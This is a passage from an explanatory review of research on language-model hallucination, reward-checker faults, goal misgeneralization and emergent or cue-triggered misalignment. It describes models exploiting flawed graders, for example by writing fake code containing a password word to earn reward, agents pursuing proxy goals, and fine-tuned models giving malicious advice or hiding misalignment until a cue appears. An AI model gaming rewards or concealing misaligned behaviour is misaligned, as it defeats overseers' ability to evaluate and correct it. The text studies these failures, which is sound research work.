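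If a model always answers "I don't know" to a question that the training text always answers, $\delta$ is 1 and the bound drops to zero or below. The theorem therefore allows a model without errors, provided it is badly calibrated to its training text. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A program that has a database of answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, would not hallucinate.

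They expect $\delta$ to be small after pretraining. If it were not, scaling the probabilities of all the texts above the threshold up or down would reduce the loss, so training would not yet have reached a minimum. Later training by reward has a different aim and can destroy this calibration, so the bound applies mainly to *base models*, which have only been pretrained.

### Facts that appear once

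Grammar and spelling follow patterns that a model can learn from other examples. Birthdays mostly don't, so the model either saw the date or has to guess. For facts of this type, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99 percent over the facts and the training data,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $N$ is the number of training statements, $|E|$ is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question, and $s$ is the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once. In their example, if 20 percent of birthday facts appear once in the training text, a base model should give a wrong date at least 20 percent of the time.

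Facts that appear only once in the training text matter to the error rate because they provide an estimate of how much the text left out, even though a model could memorize all of them. The share of a sample that occurs exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new, a result that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthday statements concern people mentioned only once, about a fifth of new birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays never came up, and the model errs on those questions.

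The figure of 20 percent leaves out the correction terms, which matter for smaller datasets. With perfect calibration, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 18.9 percent for a billion birthday statements and 15.3 percent for 10 million, but no guaranteed minimum for 100,000. The theorem also shows that, with a billion statements, a calibrated learner exists that errs on no more than about 20 percent of questions, so the estimate is close to exact in that case.

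The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact can be worded in only one way, and that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors if the first two assumptions fail. The proof also assumes that each answer is random and independent of all the others. Relaxing this last assumption should lower the error rate, because other facts often provide clues to the answer. For example, a model that has never seen a scientist's birth year can still estimate it from the date of her doctorate.

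In a revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report that follow-up experiments largely corroborate the link between hallucinations, calibration and facts seen once. They add that the link does not explain why language models have often invented references, since books and articles usually appear in many places, such as personal web pages and other people's reference lists. They suggest that neural networks may represent bibliographic facts poorly.

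The general bound also covers errors caused by capability limits. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s, predicts each word from the previous two. If it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only the words "out of" both times, so it can't distinguish the case for "her mind" from the case for "his mind". Across the two prompts, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found one. We therefore can't tell from a high hallucination rate alone whether the facts were missing or the model was inadequate.

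The result about facts seen once would explain invented answers about, say, a special warranty that a supplier announced in a single notice. It doesn't explain why the shop's assistant gets the refund period for headphones wrong, because that policy applies to every electronic product and many documents repeat it.

### When a guess pays

A base model guesses because it imitates text. Further training could teach it to say "I don't know", but whether that pays depends on the scoring. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $c$ points. A model whose answer has a probability $p$ of being right can expect to score

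$$p - (1-p)\,c$$

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero, which means when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

In the refund example, seven in ten help pages give 60 days for electronics. A learner with no other evidence is 70 percent confident in that answer.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Expected score for "60 days" | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.70 | "60 days" |
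| 1 | 50% | 0.40 | "60 days" |
| 3 | 75% | −0.20 | "I don't know" |
| 9 | 90% | −2.00 | "I don't know" |

(The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for a 75 percent threshold as 2. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which tests whether open models follow such rules, uses the correct value of 3.)

When wrong answers carry no penalty, even a guess with a 1 percent chance of being right has a better expected score than abstaining. Most benchmarks use this rule. Of ten widely used ones that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. It answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

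The scoring rule is at fault for this type of error, because the learner is already doing what earns the most points. Raising the penalty from 1 to 3 changes the assistant's best response from "60 days" to "I don't know", even though it knows nothing new. More training under the old rule would only make it guess more consistently. The evidence still matters because it determines which questions the model is uncertain about, and the scoring then determines whether that uncertainty leads to a wrong answer or no answer.

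How much benchmarks shape models is less clear than the scoring arithmetic. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper for general readers, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They influence models indirectly, because developers choose data, methods and models partly by evaluation scores. The arithmetic applies more directly to reward-based fine-tuning when the reward only marks answers right or wrong.

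### What happened when researchers changed the scoring

In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested four models from late 2025 on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They also tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Without the safeguard, GPT-5 answered 49 percent of the questions correctly and about 44 percent incorrectly. With it, wrong answers fell to about 14 percent and right answers to 42 percent. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. But if each right answer earns one point, each wrong answer loses one and abstentions score zero, the safeguard raises the average score from 0.05 to 0.28.

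The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each question, offering partial credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentives as a penalty. At the equivalent of a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score without the safeguard rose from 0.05 to 0.18, so stating the rule was enough to improve its choices somewhat. All the models abstained more as the stakes rose, but not nearly enough. At the equivalents of penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better never to answer.

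Putting the penalty into training has not reliably solved this either. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier method that stated a required accuracy in each training question and set the penalty to match. The trained model's hallucination rate hardly changed when the required accuracy did. The paper also cites an argument that a model of limited capacity cannot learn the best behavior for every penalty at once, whereas Kalai and colleagues had suggested that one model might be best at all thresholds if the question states which applies.

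These results weaken the claim that scoring is the whole problem. Ordinary scoring rewards guessing, so guessing is reasonable under it. If a model keeps guessing at the same rate after training with a penalty for wrong answers, the cause must be something about the learner or the training method.

### Answers that used to be right

A model trained on text containing the right answer may also reasonably favor a wrong one if the answer changed over time. Suppose a shop's refund period was 60 days for nine years and 14 days in the tenth, the last year before training, and people mentioned the current period online equally often each year. Nine in ten mentions then give 60 days. Pretraining normally gives old and new sentences the same weight, so a model that predicts this text well will favor 60 days by nine to one whenever the question has no date.

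The shop that averaged all its past sales while the going price was gradually changing made the same mistake. The real imbalance may be worse than nine to one, because people keep writing about a year long after it ends, so the latest facts have had the least time to accumulate mentions.

Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, measured the effect in models of that period. They built 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different right answers between 2000 and 2023, and compared the models' answers with the right answers for each year. In a manual check of 200 questions, 92.5 percent were sound. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how many words it shared with the reference answer.

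Llama 2, whose pretraining data ran to September 2022, matched the answers for 2019 best. The 70-billion-weight version scored 17.2 against the answers for 2022, and 55.9 when each of its answers was scored against the year it matched best. The second score is inflated because each answer had up to 24 chances to match, but it suggests that many of the wrong answers had once been right.

| Model or method (70 billion weights) | Score for 2022 |
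|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 17.2 |
| Tülu 2, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions | 16.2 |
| Llama 2, with the year 2022 and five examples in the prompt | 27.4 |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned on answers for 2022 | 27.9 |

Ordinary fine-tuning had left the outdated answers in place, as Tülu 2's score shows. Fine-tuning on 5,000 questions with answers for 2022 raised the score by 62 percent, although neither the training questions nor the test questions mentioned a year. The test questions came from different Wikipedia pages, and the gain was no larger for those that resembled the training questions, so the model was probably not just memorizing new facts. A model trained instead on answers from random years did not shift toward recent ones. Fine-tuning could also move the model toward older answers, as training on answers for 2010 multiplied its score for that year by 2.8.

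The model had evidently stored newer answers that it did not give by default. For some questions, then, it lacked evidence of which year the user meant. Naming the year in the prompt supplied that evidence, as dates on the shop's help pages would, and helped almost as much as fine-tuning. But a score of 27.9 is still low. Llama 2 had seen data from only part of 2022, and Zhao and colleagues could not check which facts its training data contained, so many of the remaining errors may come from facts it never saw.

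### Checkers that reward wrong answers

A penalty for wrong answers helps only if the grader can detect them. In fine-tuning by reward, the grader is often a program or another language model, and both make mistakes. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately introduced errors into such a grader to see which ones do lasting damage.

The task was arithmetic with decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can mark without error. The main models were Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B. In each of 500 training steps, a model gave four answers to each of 64 questions, and the algorithm reinforced the answers that scored above the average for their question. Before training, Qwen got 20.6 percent of the questions right on a single attempt and OLMo 16.2 percent. The table shows accuracy after training with different checkers.

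| Fault in the checker | Qwen (%) | OLMo (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10 percent of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
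| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random mistakes do limited damage because they weaken the reward signal without reversing it. If a checker accepts a share $a$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $b$ of right ones, a right answer earns $1-b$ on average and a wrong one earns $a$. The difference is

$$J = 1 - a - b$$

As long as $J$ is positive, right answers still get a higher reward on average than wrong ones. Rejecting half of the right answers at random halves the signal, so learning takes longer.

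*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, finds the same general pattern, with some limits. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02 percent on a mathematics benchmark when the checker reversed its verdicts on 40 percent of the questions, against 75.85 percent with correct verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30 percent were reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4. OLMo's 80.0 percent in the table also looks like more than a short delay, at least within 500 steps.

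A checker that systematically rejects right answers does little lasting harm if the model can find another way to give them. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues had the checker reject every answer in English. At first it rejected almost every right answer, but Qwen learned to reply in Chinese, OLMo learned to confuse the language detector with repeated English words, and both went on to improve at arithmetic. If the checker rejects everything on a topic, however it is written, the model gets no useful signal there and cannot improve.

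A checker that systematically accepts certain wrong answers is more dangerous because the model can learn to produce them. With the checker that accepted near misses, almost every wrong answer earned the reward by about step 50. All four answers to a question then scored the same, which left nothing to reinforce, and accuracy stopped rising. With "python" as the password, the models learned to write imitation computer code followed by an invented result, and lost the ability to do the sums.

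### Why the checker's error rate did not predict the outcome

A checker's error rate can change during training because it depends on the answers the model gives, which also change. The researchers tested this with three-word phrases, training a separate copy of the model with each phrase as the password. For each phrase, they measured how often the untrained model used it and whether answers containing it were more or less accurate than other answers to the same question. They call the second measure the *conditional advantage*.

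| Phrase | Answers containing it at first | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

"To the result" and "Reason step by" were about equally common, but rewarding them had very different effects. "To the result" is part of a normal explanation of a sum, so the model kept doing arithmetic while using the phrase more. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions, and the model learned to repeat those instead of answering. "Let me verify" was also associated with worse answers, but it was rarer, and correct answers without it earned enough reward that the phrase disappeared before it could become dominant.

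Other comparisons support this explanation. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, either above or below, accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than one that accepted both. Yet training went worse with the one-sided checker, especially for OLMo, probably because its reward pushed the model toward consistent over- or underestimates. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so the checker that ruined the base models did not harm it.

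In the shop example, suppose a program marks each refund answer against a randomly chosen help page on the topic, and the assistant always answers either 14 or 60 days. Seven in ten electronics pages are out of date, so for electronics the program rejects 70 percent of right answers and accepts 70 percent of wrong ones. By the same reasoning as before, $J = 1 - 0.7 - 0.7 = -0.4$, and the assistant is trained to say "60 days". If electronics make up a tenth of the questions and all the other pages are correct, the program misjudges only 7 percent of answers overall, and a manager who checked only that figure would probably consider the program accurate enough.

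A faulty reward can also look like a capability limit. A developer who saw OLMo stall at 54 percent might conclude that a model with 7 billion weights can't do better at these sums, but with correct marking it reaches 93.5 percent. Correct marking in only one step out of ten mostly removed the stalls, while preventing the "python" collapse required it in every second step.

Egashira and colleagues planted simple faults in a simple task, and real checkers vary more. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a language model acting as judge approved stock opening phrases, and 94.26 percent of the trained model's outputs ended up as the words "Thought Process:". In another, incomplete software tests inflated the training reward but did not affect accuracy on new problems. An exploitable fault is therefore a reason for suspicion, but a model may not find and use it.

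### Reasonable errors without a sense of uncertainty

None of these arguments requires a model to estimate its own reliability. When wrong answers carry no penalty, answering is best at every level of confidence, so a model that tracks its chance of being right will behave exactly like one that doesn't. The bound's calibration condition is also weak. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that has learned no language and gives every text the same probability satisfies it perfectly. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which trains and tests models with a version of the penalty rule, similarly points out that the rule favors abstaining when an answer is likely to be wrong but does not ensure that the model can identify those cases.

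A penalty for wrong answers tests whether a model can use an estimate of its own reliability to decide which questions to skip. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the stated penalty step by step while asking models how confident they were. Their stated confidence stayed about the same, as it should, since a penalty does not change what a model knows. But although the models could report doubt, they kept answering very hard questions even when the penalty made abstaining the better choice, and their scores fell below zero.

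Even a model that abstains at the right times may not be using an estimate of its own reliability. It could have learned that questions on certain topics, or with certain wording, tend to lead to wrong answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) therefore asks each of 1,000 multiple-choice questions twice, first without and then with the option to abstain, and tests whether confidence in the first round predicts abstention in the second after controlling for question difficulty. Such confidence measurements, covered in "What the pattern of errors reveals", are necessary because an assistant that says "60 days" may be weighing conflicting pages or simply repeating the most common phrase.

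## How a model learns the wrong objective and keeps it

A faulty checker can teach a model wrong answers, but a model can also learn a wrong objective from correct rewards if a simpler goal earns almost the same reward throughout training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes *goal misspecification*, in which a developer or user gives the system an imperfect goal, from *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the system draws a wrong general lesson from its training. The refund assistant's history includes both. Customers' ratings rewarded pleasing answers, while the shop's checked conversations rewarded only correct ones but left the proxy goal intact.

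### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used *agents*, programs that learn by reward how to act in an environment. Their best-known example uses a video game called CoinRun, in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is the only source of reward, and reaching it earns 10 points and ends the level. The researchers trained the agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall, then tested it on levels with the coin in random places.

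The agent still dodged the enemies and reached the far end, but it generally ignored the coin on the way. It had never earned points just for reaching the end, but in training, going right had always led to the coin.

Langosco and colleagues counted failures of skill, in which the agent died or got stuck, separately from failures of objective, in which it missed the coin and reached the end. They also worked out how often an agent would miss the coin if the coin were invisible. The trained agent missed it less often than that, so the coin had some influence on its behavior. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agent go for it far more reliably, and raising that percentage helped further.

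The agent's wrong objective could have been "move right" or "go to the end wall". Its network had an *actor*, which chose the moves, and a *critic*, which estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest beside the end wall, and showing a coin made no discernible difference to them. So the researchers built levels with a wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. "Move right" therefore describes the actor better than "go to the wall", and one training run had produced different proxies in the actor and the critic.

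### Why these were not failures of skill

An agent that reaches the wrong place may have lost its way. To rule this out, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of its path $\tau$. Either the path comes from an agent pursuing some goal, or it comes from a "device" that follows fixed reactions to whatever is in front of it. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization if the agent earns little reward and, on average,

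$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau)$$

They checked this definition on paths they built in a simple grid. The calculation gave a 99.99 percent probability that an agent had produced a path leading efficiently to the goal's old position, compared with about 7 percent for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorized route. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

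*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the requirement that the model be capable of the intended goal in the new situation, in roughly the Codex paper's sense of "capable". This brings its definition close to that paper's "intent misaligned". In the main example, an agent had to visit colored spheres in an order it didn't know, alongside a partner that did know it. The agent learned to follow the partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, repeatedly incurring penalties even though its inputs included its past rewards.

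When the agent's view was instead turned upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This was a failure of skill, and it hurt the score much less. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1 in this game, while one that competently follows a bad guide gets a large negative score.

The same thing can happen without any change to a model's weights. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, a prompt with ten example dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then works out a sum. Gopher did well on problems with one or three unknowns. But when the problem was 6 + 2, it tended to output "What's 6?" before answering, although the prompt included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known. Every example had unknowns to ask about, so the examples fit the rule "always ask a question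 before answering" as well as they fit the intended rule, "ask only for what is missing".

In another of their games, the right behavior changed partway through. An agent earned points for collecting apples, lost points when monsters hit it, and could pick up shields for protection. The researchers trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around, and tested it on 200-step episodes. After the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included the period without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

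### A wrong objective that costs almost nothing in training

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) worked out how rare training situations that separate a proxy goal from the intended one must be for a model to keep the proxy. They call a training situation a *level* and a rule for choosing actions a *policy*. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended one. It is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than a set amount $C$. The share of distinguishing levels is $\alpha$ in training and a larger $\beta$ after deployment.

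Training rarely finds the very best policy, so they assume only that it finds one whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Returns lie between 0 and 1. They prove that if

$$\alpha \le \varepsilon$$

then at least one policy that training could accept pursues the proxy goal perfectly after deployment and falls short on the intended goal by more than $\beta C$.

One of their examples is a maze in which a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. The proxy goal is to reach the corner. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in 1 percent of the training levels. In the other 99 percent, a mouse that ignores the cheese and heads for the corner does as well as possible. In the remaining 1 percent, it can lose at most the full return of 1. Its average loss is therefore at most

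$$0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.01$$

If the best policy earns 0.9 in every level and the corner policy earns nothing when the cheese is outside the corner, their training averages are 0.900 and 0.891. A developer would struggle to see that difference. If returns vary between levels with a standard deviation of 0.3, it takes about 1,100 test levels just to reduce the standard error of one average to the size of the gap. In deployment mazes where the cheese is always outside the corner, the two policies earn 0.9 and 0.

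The theorem shows that training can accept the corner policy, but not that it will. Whether it does depends on the network's inductive bias, which the proof omits by design.

### How many distinguishing levels it took

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then trained agents in three kinds of maze, varying the share $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 10 percent, with runs at 0 and 100 percent for comparison. They tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels. The table shows roughly how large $\alpha$ had to be for ordinary training to produce the intended behavior.

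| Maze | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on non-distinguishing levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in distinguishing levels, so they had not simply failed to learn. The CoinRun agent had needed only about 2 percent, so no single share is safe for every task.

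A theory of how training progresses suggests why the proxy comes first. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, study an idealized learner that weighs a policy's regret (here, its shortfall from the best policy) against its complexity. Leaving out smaller terms and a scaling constant, after $n$ episodes this learner favors the policy with the lowest value of

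$$nG + \lambda \log n$$

where $G$ is the regret and $\lambda$ measures complexity. A low $\lambda$ means, roughly, that many nearby settings of the weights work about equally well. Early in training, a simple policy can win despite its higher regret.

Their experiment with a real network followed this pattern. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the maze in the rest. At first the agent moved up or left with equal probability. Later it headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. At each change, regret fell sharply and measured complexity rose.

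The formula also suggests that rare distinguishing levels prolong the proxy stage. Suppose, for illustration, that the cheese policy's complexity is 10 units higher than the corner policy's. With the returns from the earlier example, the corner policy's regret is 0.09 when 10 percent of levels are distinguishing and 0.009 when 1 percent are. The idealized learner would then switch to the cheese policy after about 730 episodes at 10 percent and about 10,300 at 1 percent. Longer training may help less in practice. In the dish maze, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that extending ordinary training much further improved robustness only slightly.

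### Choosing levels by regret

A developer who doesn't know the proxy goal can't just add more distinguishing levels, but can look for levels where the agent does much worse than it could, a shortfall called regret. For the corner-seeking mouse, regret averages only 0.009 over the training mix but is 0.9 in any level with the cheese elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore use an *adversary*, a program that selects training levels, to concentrate training on those with the highest regret.

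They prove that this works in the ideal case. If a policy's worst regret over all possible levels is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable, its return after deployment is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, whatever the mix of those levels. A policy that sees the whole level could in principle be optimal in all of them, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero and this policy's worst regret is at most $\varepsilon$. The adversary could have chosen the deployment mix, so regret in deployment can't exceed that worst case.

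In practice, regret-based selection lowered the share of distinguishing levels needed to prevent misgeneralization in most cases. In the corner maze, every version tested succeeded with 1 percent, and some with less. The most powerful version, which also edited levels and computed the best possible return exactly, prevented misgeneralization in all three mazes at every positive share tested.

But developers usually have to estimate the best possible return, so a more practical version used the agent's highest score in each level as the estimate. In the keys-and-chests maze, where high scores on distinguishing levels rarely happen by chance, these estimates misled the level-editing adversary, and it did worse than ordinary training. Selection also can't amplify levels that never appear, so if training includes no distinguishing levels, it fails unless the edits can create some. It also relies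 on correct rewards in these unusual levels, so for the shop, someone has to find conversations with upset customers and grade them against the real policy.

### When a reasonable reading becomes a wrong objective

Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese that is always in the same corner. The training data fit seeking the cheese and seeking the corner equally well, so no learner could tell which goal the developer meant, and a mouse that learns to seek the corner has made no mistake about the data. A misgeneralized objective therefore begins as a reasonable interpretation of ambiguous evidence, and at that stage we could just as well attribute the error to unresolved uncertainty.

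Examples that distinguish the two goals help tell these explanations apart. A learner weighing both goals could rule out the corner after a single level in which reaching the cheese earned reward and reaching the corner did not. Yet when 1 percent of levels supplied that evidence, ordinary training in the corner maze still produced agents that sought the corner. The evidence was no longer ambiguous, but the correction earned too little reward to change the policy. The image classifiers in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* similarly kept relying on the misleading box.

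A network that couldn't learn to find cheese in other places would also be slow to respond, so we also need to check competence. The corner-seeking agents could navigate unfamiliar mazes, and the same kind of network learned the intended goal when the share was higher, so limited skill or network size is an unlikely explanation. These results don't rule out inductive bias, which influences which goal a network learns.

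These signs are less clear outside a game. When training data may contain mistakes, it can be reasonable for a model to discount a few odd examples. If 10 of the shop's 1,000 conversations show an upset customer hearing about the 14-day limit, and the other 990 fit the proxy goal, those 10 could look like staff errors. A weak response to distinguishing examples is therefore poor evidence for a wrong objective when there are only a few of them, but much better evidence when there are many and they are consistent.

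### A narrow lesson that spreads

Language models can also generalize much more broadly from fine-tuning than the examples require. Betley and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on insecure code, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this *emergent misalignment*.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that bad advice has the same effect. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and gave each question a correct, a subtly wrong and an obviously wrong answer. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on one set of answers at a time and tested it with 44 varied prompts, counting answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong answers in any field led to broad misalignment, while training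 on correct answers did not. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

The effect also appeared without bad text to copy, when the researchers trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reward. Their grader favored wrong answers, and the model became misaligned in several fields. A reward carries far less information than a written answer, so they suggest that training strengthened something the model already contained.

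To find it, they compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a tool that breaks this activity into *features*, each linked to a recognizable kind of text. The feature that most affects misalignment, which they call the "toxic persona", responds mostly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original model's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activity suppressed such answers.

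Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, some of them villains. Bad car advice fits both "give bad advice about cars" and "behave like a villain", and strengthening a villain the model can already imitate reduces the training error. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) partly supports this explanation. In four open models, the researchers could induce misalignment in up to 62 percent of answers by strengthening single features, and could bring misaligned models back almost to normal. But fine-tuning on human-written documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause misalignment, whereas fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs made from the same material did.

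This case differs from CoinRun because the training answers were bad. A model that writes insecure code after this training has learned what it was trained to do. Only the spread to other subjects resembles goal misgeneralization. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found this spread consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Stopping the fine-tuning early avoided it in most cases and kept more than 90 percent of task performance.

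### How easily it reversed

After fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 insecure programs, Wang and colleagues trained it further on correct examples. About 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1 percent, which came from a single ambiguous answer. A similar amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to the insecure code, lowered it to 0.5 percent. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes this as evidence that good behavior also generalizes strongly.

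The reversal was incomplete on a wider set of tests. Every kind of misbehavior declined, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 training steps. The model retrained on health advice also still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on another subject mainly stops the fault from spreading and does less to remove it. They caution that their result applies to this type of misalignment, not to misaligned behavior in general.

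Other researchers have found similar reversals in open models. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) paired 12 sources of misalignment with 12 kinds of corrective data in each of three models. Misalignment was low after most kinds of correction, regardless of its original source.

A fast reversal can be misleading, though. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 14 billion weights alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign it, and it then stayed aligned through a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and a second round of risky advice did misalign the model again. This suggests that a model can respond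 to the style of corrective examples as well as their content, although the study tested only one model and doesn't show that the OpenAI result has the same flaw.

### Misalignment that waits for a cue

In *Conditional misalignment* (April 2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested whether common remedies remove emergent misalignment or only confine it to certain contexts. They asked models eight open-ended questions in the usual way and again with a cue from the bad training data. For models trained on insecure code, the cue was an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, which has nothing to do with causing harm.

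| Remedy | Model | Misaligned, no cue (%) | Misaligned, with cue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix 20% insecure code with 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| Mix 20% insecure code with 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| Train on 10,000 harmless chats afterwards | GPT-4o | Near 0 | 0.41 |
| Have users request insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0 | 7.1 |

In the last row, the cue was a sentence saying the user was preparing class materials. The same remedy left almost no misalignment in GPT-4o, even with the cue.

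A cue can also be a topic. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20 percent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

Some cues were hard to predict. In *inoculation prompting*, the developer adds an instruction to the bad training examples that makes the behavior seem acceptable, so that the model is less likely to adopt it elsewhere. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on data that had taught GPT-4.1 to answer as Adolf Hitler whenever a question came with a certain formatting request. Without an added instruction, the model named itself as Hitler in 31 percent of answers to such questions. After training with the instruction "When roleplaying,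 adopt an unexpected character", it almost never did so when tested without that instruction. Including the instruction in the test prompt raised the rate to nearly 100 percent. Telling the model *never* to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers, though results varied widely between training runs.

The training method made a difference. When GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions, using answers that it had generated itself, 11.6 percent of its replies to the eight test questions were misaligned if the training instruction was present. With answers from another model, the figure was 21.6 percent. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including written-out reasoning in the training examples also reduced the effect. All of this was small-scale fine-tuning on examples, and the researchers did not test training by reward. (The section "Tests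 of belief and objective in large language models" covers studies of Claude models.)

### Do the two studies conflict?

In both the OpenAI study and the study by Dubiński and colleagues, a fairly small amount of good data almost eliminated misaligned answers to ordinary questions. Dubiński and colleagues also asked the same sort of questions with a cue added, which the OpenAI team's main test did not do. The OpenAI study still contains a hint of the later result, since the model retrained on health advice kept some tendency to write insecure code.

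The strongest evidence that misalignment can be hidden comes from mixed training, not from correcting a model afterwards. After correction with 10,000 harmless chats, the model gave misaligned answers to 0.41 percent of prompts with the cue, against 22.3 percent for the 20 percent mixture. The remaining misalignment was real, because the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, and it was concentrated in two of the eight questions. But it was so rare that a tester who collected 100 answers with the right cue would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no misaligned ones.

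Dubiński and colleagues explain their results by dividing what a model learns into a general tendency to misbehave and a tendency tied to particular contexts. Harmless chats are evidence against the general tendency, but they don't show how to behave when the prompt looks like a programming task, so "behave well" and "behave well except around code" fit them almost equally well. Examples of secure code would distinguish the two, which may be why they did more than health advice to correct the coding habit in the OpenAI study. Dubiński and colleagues used general chat and instruction data for their follow-up training, so it is unknown whether a few thousand secure programs would have removed the remaining 0.41 percent.

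### Whether "objective" is the right word

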